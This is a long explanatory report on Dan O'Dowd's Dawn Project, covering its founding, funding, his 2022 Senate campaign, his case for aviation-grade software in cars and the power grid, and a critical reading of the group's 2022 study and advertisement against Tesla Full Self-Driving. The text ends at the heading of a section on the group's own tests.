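# The founding and mission of Dan O'Dowd's Dawn Project

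## Who founded the Dawn Project, and who pays for it?

The Dawn Project is an American group that campaigns to remove unreliable and hackable software from machines and services that lives depend on. Dan O'Dowd, a software entrepreneur from Santa Barbara, California, founded it around 2021 and pays for it himself. Its stated mission is to "make computers safe for humanity". Most of its public campaigning has focused on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a paid driver-assistance package that steers, brakes and turns on city streets but requires a human driver to supervise.

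The group is concerned with safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people, such as flight controls, brakes and power grids. O'Dowd has sold software for such systems for four decades. His career gives him some standing to criticize other people's software, but it is also why his critics distrust the criticism.

### O'Dowd and Green Hills Software

O'Dowd started in mathematics at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and switched to computing partly because programming meant a guaranteed job. He graduated in 1976 with an engineering degree because Caltech didn't yet have a computer science department. In *Alumni Profile*, an interview in the Caltech magazine ENGenious, he said he was already studying his own process at the time. He described finding an old envelope marked "September 1976" that held a month's record of every bug he had hit as a programmer, the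 mistakes he had made and how long each fix took.

O'Dowd began his career at APh Technological Consulting, where he worked on early programming tools for microprocessors, which went into Mattel's first handheld electronic games. At National Semiconductor from 1978 to 1982, he managed compiler and operating-system development and designed the architecture of a 32-bit processor. In 1982, he and Carl Rosenberg founded Green Hills Software, which O'Dowd still runs.

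Green Hills sells to companies that build embedded systems, which are computers inside a machine that do a fixed job, such as controlling an engine or a radio. An operating system is the software that shares out a computer's processor and memory among its programs. In a brake controller, a late answer can be as bad as a wrong one, so the operating system must always give each program its turn on time and stop a faulty program from corrupting the rest. Green Hills' main operating system of this type is INTEGRITY. The company also sells compilers and debugging tools.

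The E-Sylum's *Dan O'Dowd Takes on Tesla* (2022), an item in a coin collectors' newsletter, quotes at length from a Washington Post profile that says his company's first big sale was to the maker of the B-1B bomber. O'Dowd also claims credit for the operating systems of the B-2, B-52, F-35, F-22 and F-16, and says that most modern aircraft use INTEGRITY. Outside support for the product's quality came in 2008, when the US government's security certification body, run by the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, approved a version called INTEGRITY-178B at Evaluation Assurance Level 6+. It was the first operating system the body had approved at that level. The scale has seven levels, and the upper ones require progressively more rigorous evidence about a product's design and testing. O'Dowd's claim that the software "never fails and can't be hacked"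 goes well beyond what such a certificate establishes.

Green Hills had also campaigned in public before. In the 1990s it signed a 99-year agreement with Wind River Systems, another maker of embedded software tools, to support their shared customers. The agreement ended after a lawsuit in 2005. Around that time, Wind River embraced Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone may read and change, and Green Hills began campaigning publicly against open-source software in projects related to national security. Green Hills argued on security grounds, but it was also opposing software that a direct competitor had just adopted. This is an awkward precedent for O'Dowd, who now says his campaign against Tesla has nothing to do with business.

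### From a general worry to a campaign group

O'Dowd dates his alarm to about 2015. In Vice's *The Billionaire Running for US Senate to Ban Elon Musk's Self-Driving Cars*, a 2022 interview, he said that "somewhere around seven years ago" it dawned on him that society was handing its essential services to vulnerable software. The ENGenious interview partly supports his account. In it, he called internet-connected cars weapons of mass destruction because a hacker who found one bug could take control of millions of identical cars at once, and he did not mention Tesla.

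O'Dowd told Vice that he knew nothing of FSD until late 2021. The Post reported that a colleague told him about videos of the software that Tesla owners had put online, and he spent hours watching them. By then he was looking for a more lasting use for his money than his collection, which included coins, an Enigma machine and a Tyrannosaurus rex skull. He made Tesla's software the centrepiece of a wider campaign, which he named the Dawn Project. The public first heard of it on 16 January 2022, when the group ran a full-page advertisement against FSD in the New York Times.

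The exact founding date is less certain. TechFinitive's *Meet Dan O'Dowd, Elon Musk's least favourite billionaire*, a 2026 interview, puts it "five years ago", which would be 2021. Templeton (2022), in *Dan O'Dowd is the billionaire who says our cars & infrastructure are horribly vulnerable*, first published by Forbes, treats the January advertisement as the launch. Both could be right if O'Dowd set up the group in the last weeks of 2021 and unveiled it in the new year. Neither writer cites a registration or other filing, so the evidence supports only "around 2021".

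Sources disagree about whether the Dawn Project is a non-profit. Vice called it O'Dowd's "non-profit", but Templeton, who had talked to O'Dowd at length, wrote that it "is not a non-profit", that it would charge for services, and that Green Hills might also get business from it. Templeton is probably right, since he was addressing the question directly and Vice used the word in passing, but without a filing the legal form is not established. The legal form matters because American tax-exempt groups generally have to make their annual returns public, while private companies do not. Most of what outsiders know about the Dawn Project's money comes from O'Dowd, his staff and reporters who asked them.

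The Dawn Project's mission phrase may be older than the group. In an undated alumni award citation from Caltech, O'Dowd describes his work at Green Hills by saying, "What I do is make computers safe for humanity." The citation honours his work on fail-safe software for aircraft, self-driving cars and medical equipment, and doesn't mention Tesla or the Dawn Project. Because the citation is undated, it is unclear whether O'Dowd's use of the phrase came before the group. By January 2022 the group was using nearly the same words. Mihalascu (2022), in *NYT Ad Claims FSD Beta Would Kill Millions*, quoted its self-description as "dedicated to making computers truly safe for humanity".

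### The 2022 Senate run

On 19 April 2022, three months after the first advertisement, O'Dowd announced that he was running for the US Senate in California as a Democrat against Alex Padilla. The governor had appointed Padilla in 2021 to the seat Kamala Harris left to become vice president. "The first danger I am tackling is Elon Musk's reckless deployment," O'Dowd said of FSD in his announcement, according to The Hill's *California tech billionaire targets Elon Musk in launch of Senate campaign*.

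O'Dowd would not discuss other issues. When Vice asked how he would handle a debate, he said he would answer a question about taxes by saying that nobody was going to care about them "when cyber Armageddon hits". On national defence, he said that tanks were beside the point while an enemy could shut down the water treatment plants. He told The Hill that he avoided taking positions on other issues because voters would start judging him on those. He planned to show other politicians how many votes he had won on his issue alone. He also offered to end the campaign if the legislature promised to ban FSD from public roads, according to InsideEVs' *Billionaire Rival Attacks Tesla In Pricey Ad Campaign*.

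The advertising looks more like a national campaign against Tesla than a bid for a seat in California. His first commercial, "Unsafe at Any Speed", took its title from Ralph Nader's 1965 book on the car industry and combined owners' videos of FSD making mistakes. InsideEVs, relying on the electric-car site Electrek, reported that O'Dowd would spend millions to show such advertisements in 36 states. The FCC's *Political Files* (2022), the federal register of political advertising on American stations, include disclosure papers for his Senate advertising from 19 to 23 April, the first days of the campaign. O'Dowd told Vice that he advertised nationally because the problem affected people in New Jersey as much as Californians. Electrek and others suspected a different motive, that a candidate's free-speech rights might protect his use of other people's clips.

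A later commercial, the two-minute "Promised", did run statewide in California. ITPro's *Tech CEO Dan O'Dowd calls out Elon Musk's "false promises"* describes O'Dowd going through Musk's statements to customers and investors, including the 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis by 2020. He ended by asking whether FSD was "a trillion-dollar Ponzi scheme". By then the campaign's focus had shifted somewhat from software bugs and brakes to Musk's business conduct.

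On 7 June, Californians voted in two contests, one for the few months left of Harris's term and one for the full term after it. The California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote Summary Pages* (2022) give O'Dowd 191,531 votes (2.8%) for the unexpired term, which put him sixth, and 74,916 votes (1.1%) for the full term, which put him tenth. Padilla won more than half the vote in both.

The gap between O'Dowd's two results probably had little to do with his cause. Almost the same number of people voted in each contest, but the full-term ballot had 23 printed names and the other had eight, and on the shorter ballot he was one of only two Democratic alternatives to Padilla. His 1.1% in the full-term contest is the more realistic measure of the support his multimillion-dollar, single-issue campaign won. That result gave him very little bargaining power. The campaign may have worked better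 as publicity, and Business Post's *In Santa Barbara, a 'tech billionaire' and candidate for Senator* noted that many onlookers doubted he cared about winning at all.

### Where the money comes from and where it goes

All accounts agree that O'Dowd funds the Dawn Project, and nearly all of his money comes from Green Hills. The Post reported that he owns most of the company, and that it was worth just under $1 billion in 2019, when he sold a $150 million stake. TechFinitive reports that he has made over $1 billion in profits from it. He calls himself a "self-made billionaire", which is plausible but not certain. Even if he had owned every share before the 2019 sale, it would have left him with about $850 million in stock and $150 million in cash before tax, so whether he is a billionaire depends on past profits, growth since then and what he has collected. The Newman Numismatic Portal's *Dan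 O'Dowd* gives an insured value of $100 million for his coins alone.

O'Dowd's spending is much less well documented than his wealth. Fox Business' *Elon Musk 'trash'-talks software CEO's Full Self-Driving slam* reports that he personally paid for the January 2022 full-page advertisement in the New York Times, but gives no price. He also offered $10,000 to anyone who could name another product from a Fortune 500 company that had a critical malfunction every eight minutes, the rate he alleged for FSD. The Senate advertising cost "millions", and the press reports give no closer figure. A second full-page advertisement ran in the New York Times on 8 November 2022, according to a press release from The Dawn Project (2022).

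The firmest figure for the group's spending is for a 30-second commercial during the Super Bowl in February 2023. TechCrunch puts the cost at $598,000, and Fortune (2023) reports that the group confirmed a figure of almost $600,000 to CNN. The group's intended audience included politicians in Washington and in state capitals such as Sacramento, Austin and Albany, and it also bought full-page ads in Politico and more television time in Washington. When Vice asked O'Dowd in 2022 how much he was willing to put in, he said "What it takes."

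### The conflict-of-interest charge

Musk responded to the first advertisement by tweeting that Green Hills software was "a pile of trash" and praising Linux. He also agreed with a comment that critics of FSD "always have a huge financial interest in a competing solution". Others accused O'Dowd of acting at the request of rival carmakers, according to Fortune (2022). That accusation is hard to reconcile with the fact that, by every account, he funds the project himself. His funding doesn't settle whether he stands to gain from it.

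Green Hills does business with Tesla's competitors. O'Dowd told Vice that it sells to "almost all car companies", and BMW used its operating system in the electric iX. Drive Tesla Canada found that Green Hills' website offered to help carmakers reach the safety and security needed for "production-level" driver assistance and automated driving. TechCrunch went further, writing that the company builds its own automated driving systems and so competes directly with FSD.

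O'Dowd denies that last part, and on this narrow point he is probably right. "We do not make self-driving software," he told Vice; Green Hills sells the tools and operating systems that other companies use to build theirs. The website passage fits his description better than TechCrunch's. TechCrunch named no self-driving product made by Green Hills, and the same article gets the company's name wrong and places his Senate defeat in November instead of June.

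But a supplier can also have a financial interest. O'Dowd wants the government to hold car software to rules at least as strict as those for aircraft, and Green Hills has spent decades selling software that meets the aircraft rules. He also says that nobody else can write software that never fails. If lawmakers agreed with him, carmakers would need to buy software very similar to what he sells.

O'Dowd's most forceful reply is that his accusers own Tesla stock and are protecting its price. That may well be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on his own position. He told Fox Business that competitors are the best source of information about a product because they take it apart. This is a fair point about expertise, but it partly accepts the description of him as a competitor. He also told Fox Business that Tesla had built the original Autopilot, the forerunner of FSD, with Green Hills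 software, and that he had backed away from the project because he doubted it would work. Fox Business could not confirm this. O'Dowd likes Tesla's cars. He owned three in 2022, and his family had nine by 2026.

Templeton interviewed O'Dowd at length and concluded that the campaign was "not even remotely" a ploy to generate revenue, because there are better ways to do that. His judgement is the most useful because he was also critical of O'Dowd. He thought Tesla was an odd first target, doubted the claim of perfect software, and agreed that O'Dowd would look better at the head of a non-profit. The spending supports his conclusion, since a company that wanted more orders from carmakers would have little reason to promote a California Senate candidate on television across the country.

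## What would "making computers safe for humanity" require?

TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 884 transcript* (2026), from a technology podcast recorded that August, contains O'Dowd's fullest recent case for his mission. Together with what he told Vice in 2022, his argument runs like this:

1. Computers run the power grid, water treatment plants, hospitals, pipelines and a growing share of cars.
2. Many of them connect to the internet, so an attacker can reach them from anywhere.
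3. Much of their software is what O'Dowd calls commercial-grade, meaning ordinary code written for speed and features. Its authors expected a failure to cost someone a restart, not a life.
4. Foreign hackers are already inside some infrastructure networks, waiting for an order.
5. Machines of the same type run the same code, so one flaw can disable all of them.
6. The owners must therefore fix or replace the software, whatever it costs.

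The argument is older than the Dawn Project. When INTEGRITY passed its government security evaluation, Green Hills Software (2008) warned in a press release of a "Critical Infrastructure Crisis", and O'Dowd called his own product "the only solution" to protecting such systems.

Specialists accept much of the diagnosis. Volts' *Grid cybersecurity* is an interview with Patrick Miller, who helped write the mandatory security rules for the US grid and was the first person with federal authority to enforce them. He says engineers designed many of the grid's field devices, such as the controllers that open breakers, to work alone. Utilities networked them later, which left them easy to hack. They are also hard to patch because updates usually require a reboot, and rebooting a device the grid needs can cause a blackout.

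The point about identical code applies much better to cars than to the grid. A carmaker can send new software to its whole fleet over the internet, and any flaw in it reaches every car. The grid contains so many different devices that Miller calls hacking all of them "astronomically improbable".

O'Dowd's conclusion also goes further than his premises. Miller says that once the Chinese intruders known as Volt Typhoon are inside a utility, they use the tools already there rather than malicious software. Someone with a stolen login can open a breaker through a control program that works perfectly, so even with flawless code, utilities would still need to limit who can log in and what a command can do.

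### The aviation model

O'Dowd wants car software to follow the model of the rules for aircraft software, which he credits with the low number of airliner crashes. The main standard is DO-178C, which American and European regulators accept as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. Engineers first assign each piece of software a level based on how serious the effects of its failure would be.

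| Level | Worst result of a failure | How much of the code the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Every instruction, every branch, and every condition within a branch |
| B | Hazardous, such as a few deaths or serious injuries | Every instruction and every branch |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Every instruction |
| D | Minor | No set amount |
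| E | No effect on safety | The standard sets no requirements |

The Level A rule about conditions catches mistakes that weaker tests miss. Suppose the engines may reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and". If the tests cover only the cases where both conditions are true and where both are false, the program passes. Level A also requires tests in which each condition changes the result by itself, and a test with the lever pulled in mid-air exposes the error.

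DO-178C also requires traceability, which means developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assessor can then find untested requirements and code that no requirement calls for. Green Hills started working toward certification under the previous version, DO-178B, in 1999 and got its first Level A certification in 2002.

Tracing code to its requirements doesn't make software safe if the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted as designed on false sensor readings. The standard also covers accidents rather than attacks, so O'Dowd's case needs separate evidence on security.

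### The security evaluation

That evidence comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which independent laboratories check a product's security claims. The product was INTEGRITY-178B, a separation kernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. A separation kernel keeps programs in sealed compartments and lets them exchange data only along routes a system designer has set in advance.

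The evaluation was demanding. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011), from the government body that oversees such evaluations, describes fully automated tests that Green Hills derived from its written requirements. The company used coverage data from the tests to make sure that they reached every instruction and branch. The National Security Agency (NSA) then tried to break in and concluded that the product could resist a highly capable attacker.

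Green Hills advertises an "EAL 6+" rating for INTEGRITY, but Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* (2008) reported that the laboratory found it met none of the standard assurance levels, only a separate set of US requirements called High Robustness. NIAP repeated that finding in 2011, yet its *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), issued on the same date, gives the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness". Wind River, an old rival of Green Hills, had already cited the discrepancy to deny that INTEGRITY held the rating. Green Hills Software (2009) pointed to the wording of its certificate and argued that High Robustness was harder, with 133 requirements beyond those of the top standard level. Green Hills has the better case on substance, but "EAL 6+" is an imprecise label for what the laboratory checked.

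### How O'Dowd says his programmers work

O'Dowd goes beyond both standards with his own rules, which he calls the DAWN methodology. He says it contains about 50 techniques, built up over five decades of asking why each bug happened and how to prevent the next one.

O'Dowd's programmers write in a restricted subset of C, a language from the 1970s that is still common in embedded systems. He bans operations whose results the official definition of C leaves open, because the same line can behave differently depending on which compiler translates it. He also discourages C's standard command for copying a block of memory, because a wrong length can overwrite whatever lies next to the destination. A programmer who wants to use it must show O'Dowd and five or six experienced colleagues that the copy is both safe and necessary, and they sometimes approve.

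His best example is the race condition, a fault that depends on which of two tasks finishes first. Two tasks each compute a value and store it in the same place. The task with the right value normally stores it last, so the right value remains. Once in a million runs, something delays the other task, and its wrong value overwrites the right one. The program may run for a long time before it crashes, and by then the cause is very hard to find.

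Testing can easily miss a fault this rare. If the fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each run, a laboratory that runs the program 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. The laboratory would need about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Among a million cars that each run the program once a day, the fault would occur about once a day. And if the delay happens only in extreme cold, no number of runs in a warm laboratory will produce it.

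O'Dowd's answer is to search the program's logs for near misses. The logs show when each task stored a value, and his tools look for two stores so close together that nothing guarantees their order. They can flag this risk even in a run that gave the right answer. The idea is sound, though other programmers have had tools that detect potential races since the 1990s. But a log covers only code that ran, so the method misses any task that never started during testing.

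Writing software this way costs thousands of dollars per line, by O'Dowd's account. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines, so even at $1,000 a line, rewriting one would cost tens of billions of dollars. O'Dowd's practical solution is to write only the critical code underneath a system this way and leave the rest to others. He is less careful to make this distinction for the power grid, where he says utilities would have to redo all the software they use.

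Other researchers would start by replacing unsafe programming languages. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Foundational Security for Software* names languages such as C among the root causes of insecure software, and the laboratory's researchers are building on Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors automatically. O'Dowd partly agrees, since he says his company is developing a fully defined replacement for C. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to translate 100 million lines of widely used code into Rust by 2030 for $100 million. They cite estimates that memory errors cause around 70% of the vulnerabilities in such code. Their plan would not fix errors in a program's logic, but it is cheap enough to cover far more of the software that worries O'Dowd.

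### Software that "never fails and can't be hacked"

NIAP's findings are much narrower than O'Dowd's claim of perfect software, and NIAP expressly gave no warranty. The findings apply to one version of INTEGRITY-178B on one circuit board with one type of processor. The evaluated product contained no device drivers, the programs that operate attached hardware. The evaluators assumed that the owner would keep the machine physically secure and that trained, trustworthy people would configure it. They tested the product with part of the processor's fast memory switched off and warned that turning that memory on could have serious security consequences.

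Hardware flaws can also make well-written software insecure. Green Hills Software acknowledges that Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws, break the isolation between programs and the operating system on affected chips. The company offers mitigations and correctly says that these flaws are not bugs in its products, but a customer whose secrets leaked through them would still have been hacked.

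seL4 is a small kernel whose developers have stronger public evidence than O'Dowd and claim less. Testing covers only some of the situations a program can meet. The seL4 team instead wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do and proved that its C code follows the specification in every case, with a computer checking each step. The Engineer reported that a team of 12 took four years. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the effort at 11 person-years, excluding reusable tools, and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled code that the processor runs, and showed that the kernel can keep programs from reading or altering each other's data.

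Heiser, one of seL4's creators, says this took no more effort than conventional high-assurance development. He is an interested party, but anyone can inspect the code and proofs. The detailed evaluation of INTEGRITY is proprietary.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists assumptions that could fail, including that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors are correct, and that another 1,200 lines start the kernel properly. Heiser adds that the proofs cover only one processor core and don't rule out leaks through timing. The developers conclude that "there are no absolute guarantees about the physical world". seL4's *Fact Sheet* reports no violation of a proved property since 2009, and the Chinese carmaker NIO sells cars that run the kernel. Others besides O'Dowd can seriously claim this sort of reliability.

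INTEGRITY also appears in public vulnerability reports. NVD's *CVE-2019-7713* (2019), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in a remote-login program on INTEGRITY 5.0.4 that could corrupt memory or cause a crash. NVD's *CVE-2019-7715* describes an information leak in the same program. Interpeak, not Green Hills, made the program.

In October 2019 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a broader warning about Interpeak's networking software, which several operating systems had used. *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update E)* rates the worst flaws at 9.8 out of 10 and lists INTEGRITY versions from 2003 to 2006 as affected. *Interpeak IPnet TCP/IP Stack (Update D)* reports that Green Hills told CISA the software was a third-party add-on in those years. Green Hills also informed affected users and offered them consulting help.

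A later Green Hills networking product had a similar problem. Green Hills Software disclosed in its *GHnet v2 Product Security Advisory* that it had based the product on code from another supplier, Treck, in which outsiders had found multiple vulnerabilities. The company offered patches and said that INTEGRITY limits the damage if customers run the networking code in its own compartment, which it strongly recommends. Green Hills Software (2026) now advertises a vulnerability response team and security patches for the life of a product, which is good practice but hard to reconcile with the claim that software "can't be hacked".

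These reports describe flaws in added components, not in the certified kernel. Heiser lists INTEGRITY among commercial systems with critical vulnerabilities but doesn't describe the vulnerabilities. O'Dowd's boast may therefore be true of the kernel alone. It is false of the product that customers install, because that product imports bugs from borrowed code, the same practice he criticizes in others on the podcast. His record of never having been hacked is weak evidence, because much of it concerns military systems that outsiders can't examine.

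### Would a hacked grid mean starvation within weeks?

O'Dowd ranks the power grid as the most urgent problem. He says that without electricity, banks and payments would stop, then fuel and food deliveries would stop, and people across the United States would begin to starve within weeks. He expects attackers to destroy equipment that takes two years to replace.

The chain of consequences is credible. Alex Haddad, who manages grid security research at Sandia, a US national laboratory, describes much the same sequence in Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on*: fuel pumps stop, deliveries halt, food spoils, and hospitals and emergency services falter. But Haddad gives no death toll or timetable, and O'Dowd offered no study to support his estimate of "weeks".

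Official warnings support the claim that intruders are already inside. O'Dowd cites statements by heads of the FBI, the NSA and CISA. In February 2024 those three agencies jointly warned that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications organizations and were preparing to disrupt them in a major crisis. Miller agrees that the intruders are there and still active, but says no hacker has yet caused a blackout in the United States. Hackers have caused blackouts in Ukraine, including the 2015 outage cited by Sandia, which cut power to more than 200,000 customers for hours.

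Miller and O'Dowd disagree about how large a blackout hackers could cause. Miller says a nationwide blackout is "just not a realistic thing". North America has four grids, and the links between them keep a failure in one from taking down the others. He does think hackers could cause regional blackouts. The difference matters a great deal for the starvation claim, because O'Dowd's scenario depends on people having no unaffected area to escape to or get supplies from. A region without power could still receive food and fuel from outside.

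Miller's view still leaves cause for worry, because he agrees that large transformers take two to three years to replace and has no answer yet to an attacker who hits electricity, gas and communications in a carefully chosen order. He also says that physical threats, including squirrels and foil balloons, are orders of magnitude worse than hacking. That is reassuring about the damage so far, but it doesn't account for a coordinated attack. On this evidence, a long regional blackout is a serious risk, while nationwide starvation within weeks is a worst case that O'Dowd presents as the expected result.

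### Why utilities say no

O'Dowd says he has met with utilities and asked them to replace their software. He says they refuse because they have a trillion dollars or more invested in existing systems and already comply with every government regulation.

The regulations are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation enforces under federal authority. As Miller describes them, they seem to be more than a formality. A utility must identify the systems whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. For the more important ones, it must screen and train staff, control access, install firewalls and locks, monitor activity, approve every change, and rehearse its recovery plans. The law allows penalties above $1.8 million per violation per day, but regulators have never imposed that much and usually let utilities pay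 for repairs instead.

The standards still have large gaps. They exclude the local networks that deliver power to homes, and most of the systems they cover are classed as low-impact, with lighter requirements. They have applied to generating sites above 75 megavolt-amperes, a measure of electrical capacity, and Miller says some owners built plants of 74.5 to stay below that threshold. Regulators are lowering it to 20, but the smaller sites have no security requirements yet. Miller describes no rule that requires code to meet a standard like DO-178C. O'Dowd is right that a utility can comply fully and still run fragile software.

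Replacing that software would be slow even with the money. In MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point*, Hamed Okhravi and his coauthors expect the move to memory-safe systems to take decades and advise organizations to start with the most critical ones.

Miller favours protections that work even when the software has failed. At a water plant, engineers can fit a chlorine pipe and pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, whatever command the computer sends. On the grid, utilities can put simple electromechanical relays on their most expensive transformers and generators. Miller says this is relatively cheap, and that some large utilities already do it while others don't, because no rule requires it. O'Dowd said on the podcast that software can overcome any hardware problem. But for equipment that takes years to replace, a relay that hackers can't reprogram is probably the better first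 purchase.

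## Why was Tesla Full Self-Driving the first target?

O'Dowd considers the power grid more urgent, but he aimed his first campaign at FSD because he thought the software was poor. In late 2021, a colleague told him about owners' videos that showed FSD making mistakes on ordinary streets. SFist (2022) reported that his first advertisement called FSD "the worst software ever sold by a Fortune 500 company".

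He also objected to how Tesla tested FSD. Tesla released it as a beta, an unfinished version that users try out, and let paying customers run it on public roads, among pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to take part. On the TWiT podcast, O'Dowd contrasted these customers with the trained drivers that the robotaxi company Waymo employed during its years of testing. He told TechFinitive that Tesla's customers "didn't go to defensive driving school" and don't know what to do when the car makes a stupid mistake.

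In August 2026 a host of the podcast asked O'Dowd why he had focused on Tesla instead of the grid. He said that when he tells people a system is insecure, they insist it is secure, and he can't prove them wrong because hacking into the grid is a crime. But anyone can buy a Tesla and film what it does. This is a sensible way to campaign, but he gave the explanation more than four years after the first advertisement, so it may be partly hindsight. It also leaves a gap in his case. A car that runs a stop sign has bad driving software, but that isn't evidence that a hacker could break into the car, let alone a power station.

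O'Dowd accepts self-driving cars in principle. He told TechFinitive that Waymo "is proving that it can be done", with five laser range sensors and 19 cameras per car, and cited an analysis that credits it with 80% fewer accidents. He thinks Tesla would need to start over, which might take ten years. He also objects to the placement of the side cameras that watch for cross traffic, which sit in the pillar behind the driver's head. If a hedge blocks the view at a junction, a person can lean forward to see past it, but the car has to edge into the road. If he is right, a software update can't fully fix the problem.

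### The January 2022 advertisement

The New York Times advertisement of 16 January 2022 carried the headline "Don't be a Tesla crash test dummy". Drive Tesla Canada listed its main claims:

- FSD has a critical malfunction about every 8 minutes.
- About every 36 minutes, it makes an error that would probably cause a collision if a human didn't correct it.
- Without help, it can't reliably drive for one day without crashing, while people drive for many years between crashes.
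- Humans are thousands of times better at driving.
- If FSD drove every car by itself, "millions would die every day".

The advertisement demanded that FSD come off the roads "until it has 1000 times fewer critical malfunctions" (Tesla North, *Tesla Targeted in False NYT Ad, Elon Musk Replies to Man*, 2022). Carscoops found that the rules of the ad's $10,000 challenge to name an equally faulty product let the sponsor disqualify an entry at its "sole and absolute discretion" if it couldn't reproduce the fault across several units. Because O'Dowd's side was the judge, an unclaimed prize would do very little to prove that no other product was as faulty.

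The figures come from The Dawn Project's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022), dated 3 January. The group found 54 YouTube videos of customers trying out FSD and analysed 21 of them, totalling 7 hours and 7 minutes. Six showed version 8, from December 2020, and 15 showed version 10, from September and October 2021. The advertised rates are based only on the version 10 videos, which show 4 hours and 51 minutes of driving.

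The scorer used California's driving test for licence applicants, which lasts about 20 minutes. A candidate may make up to 15 minor errors, such as rough braking or a missed turn signal, but a single critical error means failure. Critical errors include hitting something avoidable, disobeying a sign or signal, and forcing other drivers to take evasive action. The Dawn Project added its own category, the "likely collision", for moments when FSD would almost certainly have hit a vehicle, person, pole, gate or sign if the driver had not stepped in. It acknowledged that the scorer was not a trained driving instructor.

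Version 10 made 34 critical errors, one every 8.6 minutes, and had 8 likely collisions, one every 36 minutes. Eight events are too few for a precise rate. Even if the scorer judged every clip correctly and the clips were typical, the true interval between likely collisions could be from about 18 to 84 minutes. In the four videos of the newest releases, 10.3 and 10.3.1, the scorer found three critical errors and no likely collisions in 51 minutes. At the advertised rate, 51 minutes without a likely collision would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, so this result doesn't prove that FSD had improved. But most of the footage behind the advertisement showed releases that Tesla had already replaced.

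### What a thousandfold improvement would mean

If FSD had 1,000 times fewer critical malfunctions, it would have one every 8,000 minutes, or about 133 hours. If likely collisions fell by the same factor, there would be one every 600 hours, or every 18,000 miles at an average of 30 miles per hour.

Human drivers do much better than that. The Dawn Project's study uses federal figures for 2019, when Americans drove 3.26 trillion miles and had about 6.76 million police-reported crashes, or one per 483,000 miles. A version of FSD that met the advertisement's demand would still crash about 27 times as often if nobody corrected it. The real gap is probably smaller, because many crashes involve two cars, so a given driver is in one more often than every 483,000 miles, and because police never hear about many minor bumps that the study would have counted as likely collisions. Even so, the demand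 that sounded most extreme in January 2022 was too lenient for a car with no driver, and it makes more sense as a condition for letting customers continue to supervise FSD.

The study also found that likely collisions had become 58% less frequent in the nine months between versions 8 and 10. It estimated that if this pace continued, FSD would match human drivers in 7.8 to 8.8 years, around 2030. This forecast is very weak because it relies on only nine likely collisions in one set of videos and eight in the other.

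### Would millions die every day?

The study doesn't explain how the Dawn Project arrived at "millions", but its rates do produce a figure that large. Americans drive 3.26 trillion miles a year, which at 30 miles per hour is about 300 million hours a day. If FSD drove all of those hours and had one collision every 36 minutes, it would have nearly 500 million collisions a day. About 36,000 people died on US roads in 2019, roughly one for every 190 police-reported crashes. At that ratio, FSD would kill about 2.6 million people a day in the United States alone.

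The result is based on some very unrealistic assumptions. The country has fewer than 300 million vehicles, so many of them would have to crash more than once a day. If each car stopped after its first crash, the death toll would be roughly a million on the first day and far lower on the second, because most of the cars would be wrecked. The calculation also counts knocking over a sign as equally deadly to the average police-recorded crash.

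Above all, it assumes that no driver ever intervenes. Every car with FSD had a person at the wheel, and Tesla North objected that the beta had not caused a single death since its launch. That record is weak evidence for the software, because it depended on how well drivers caught the software's mistakes and because, according to the advertisement, only thousands of cars had FSD at the time. But it does show that the "millions" figure did not apply to FSD as customers were using it. An unsupervised version would very likely have been disastrous in 2022, and the Dawn Project could have said so without the number.

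### Objections to the study

Mihalascu accused the Dawn Project of cherry-picking videos, and Carscoops called the sample "hilariously tiny". According to the study, the group avoided videos with strongly positive or negative titles and drew on as many different channels as it could. Those steps help, but they don't explain how the group chose 21 videos out of 54. They also couldn't correct for the owners' choices about what to film and upload. An enthusiast may post his smoothest drive, while someone who wants viewers may look for difficult junctions, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

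Mihalascu also complained that the group had not tested the car itself. This was a fair criticism in January 2022, but independent testing has since answered part of it. Quartz reported that in 2024 the research company AMCI Testing drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles in California, and its drivers had to take over more than 75 times. That is about once every 13 miles, or every 26 minutes at 30 miles per hour. A takeover is not the same as a likely collision or a critical error, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but AMCI's result makes it hard to dismiss the 2022 study's findings as the result of selecting certain clips.

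The more serious objection is that the Dawn Project judged supervised software as if it were unsupervised. The 36-minute claim did mention human correction, but the comparison with human drivers left it out. A fair comparison would set FSD plus an attentive driver against a driver alone, and the study has no data on that. O'Dowd replies that supervision often fails. He told TechFinitive that FSD hands control back when a crash is already inevitable, leaving the driver about a second to react. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, has a related concern. When it opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations in October 2025, it noted that the driver is fully responsible at all times, but said it would examine whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that drivers can't supervise it (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD")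 is engaged*, 2025).

### The group's own tests

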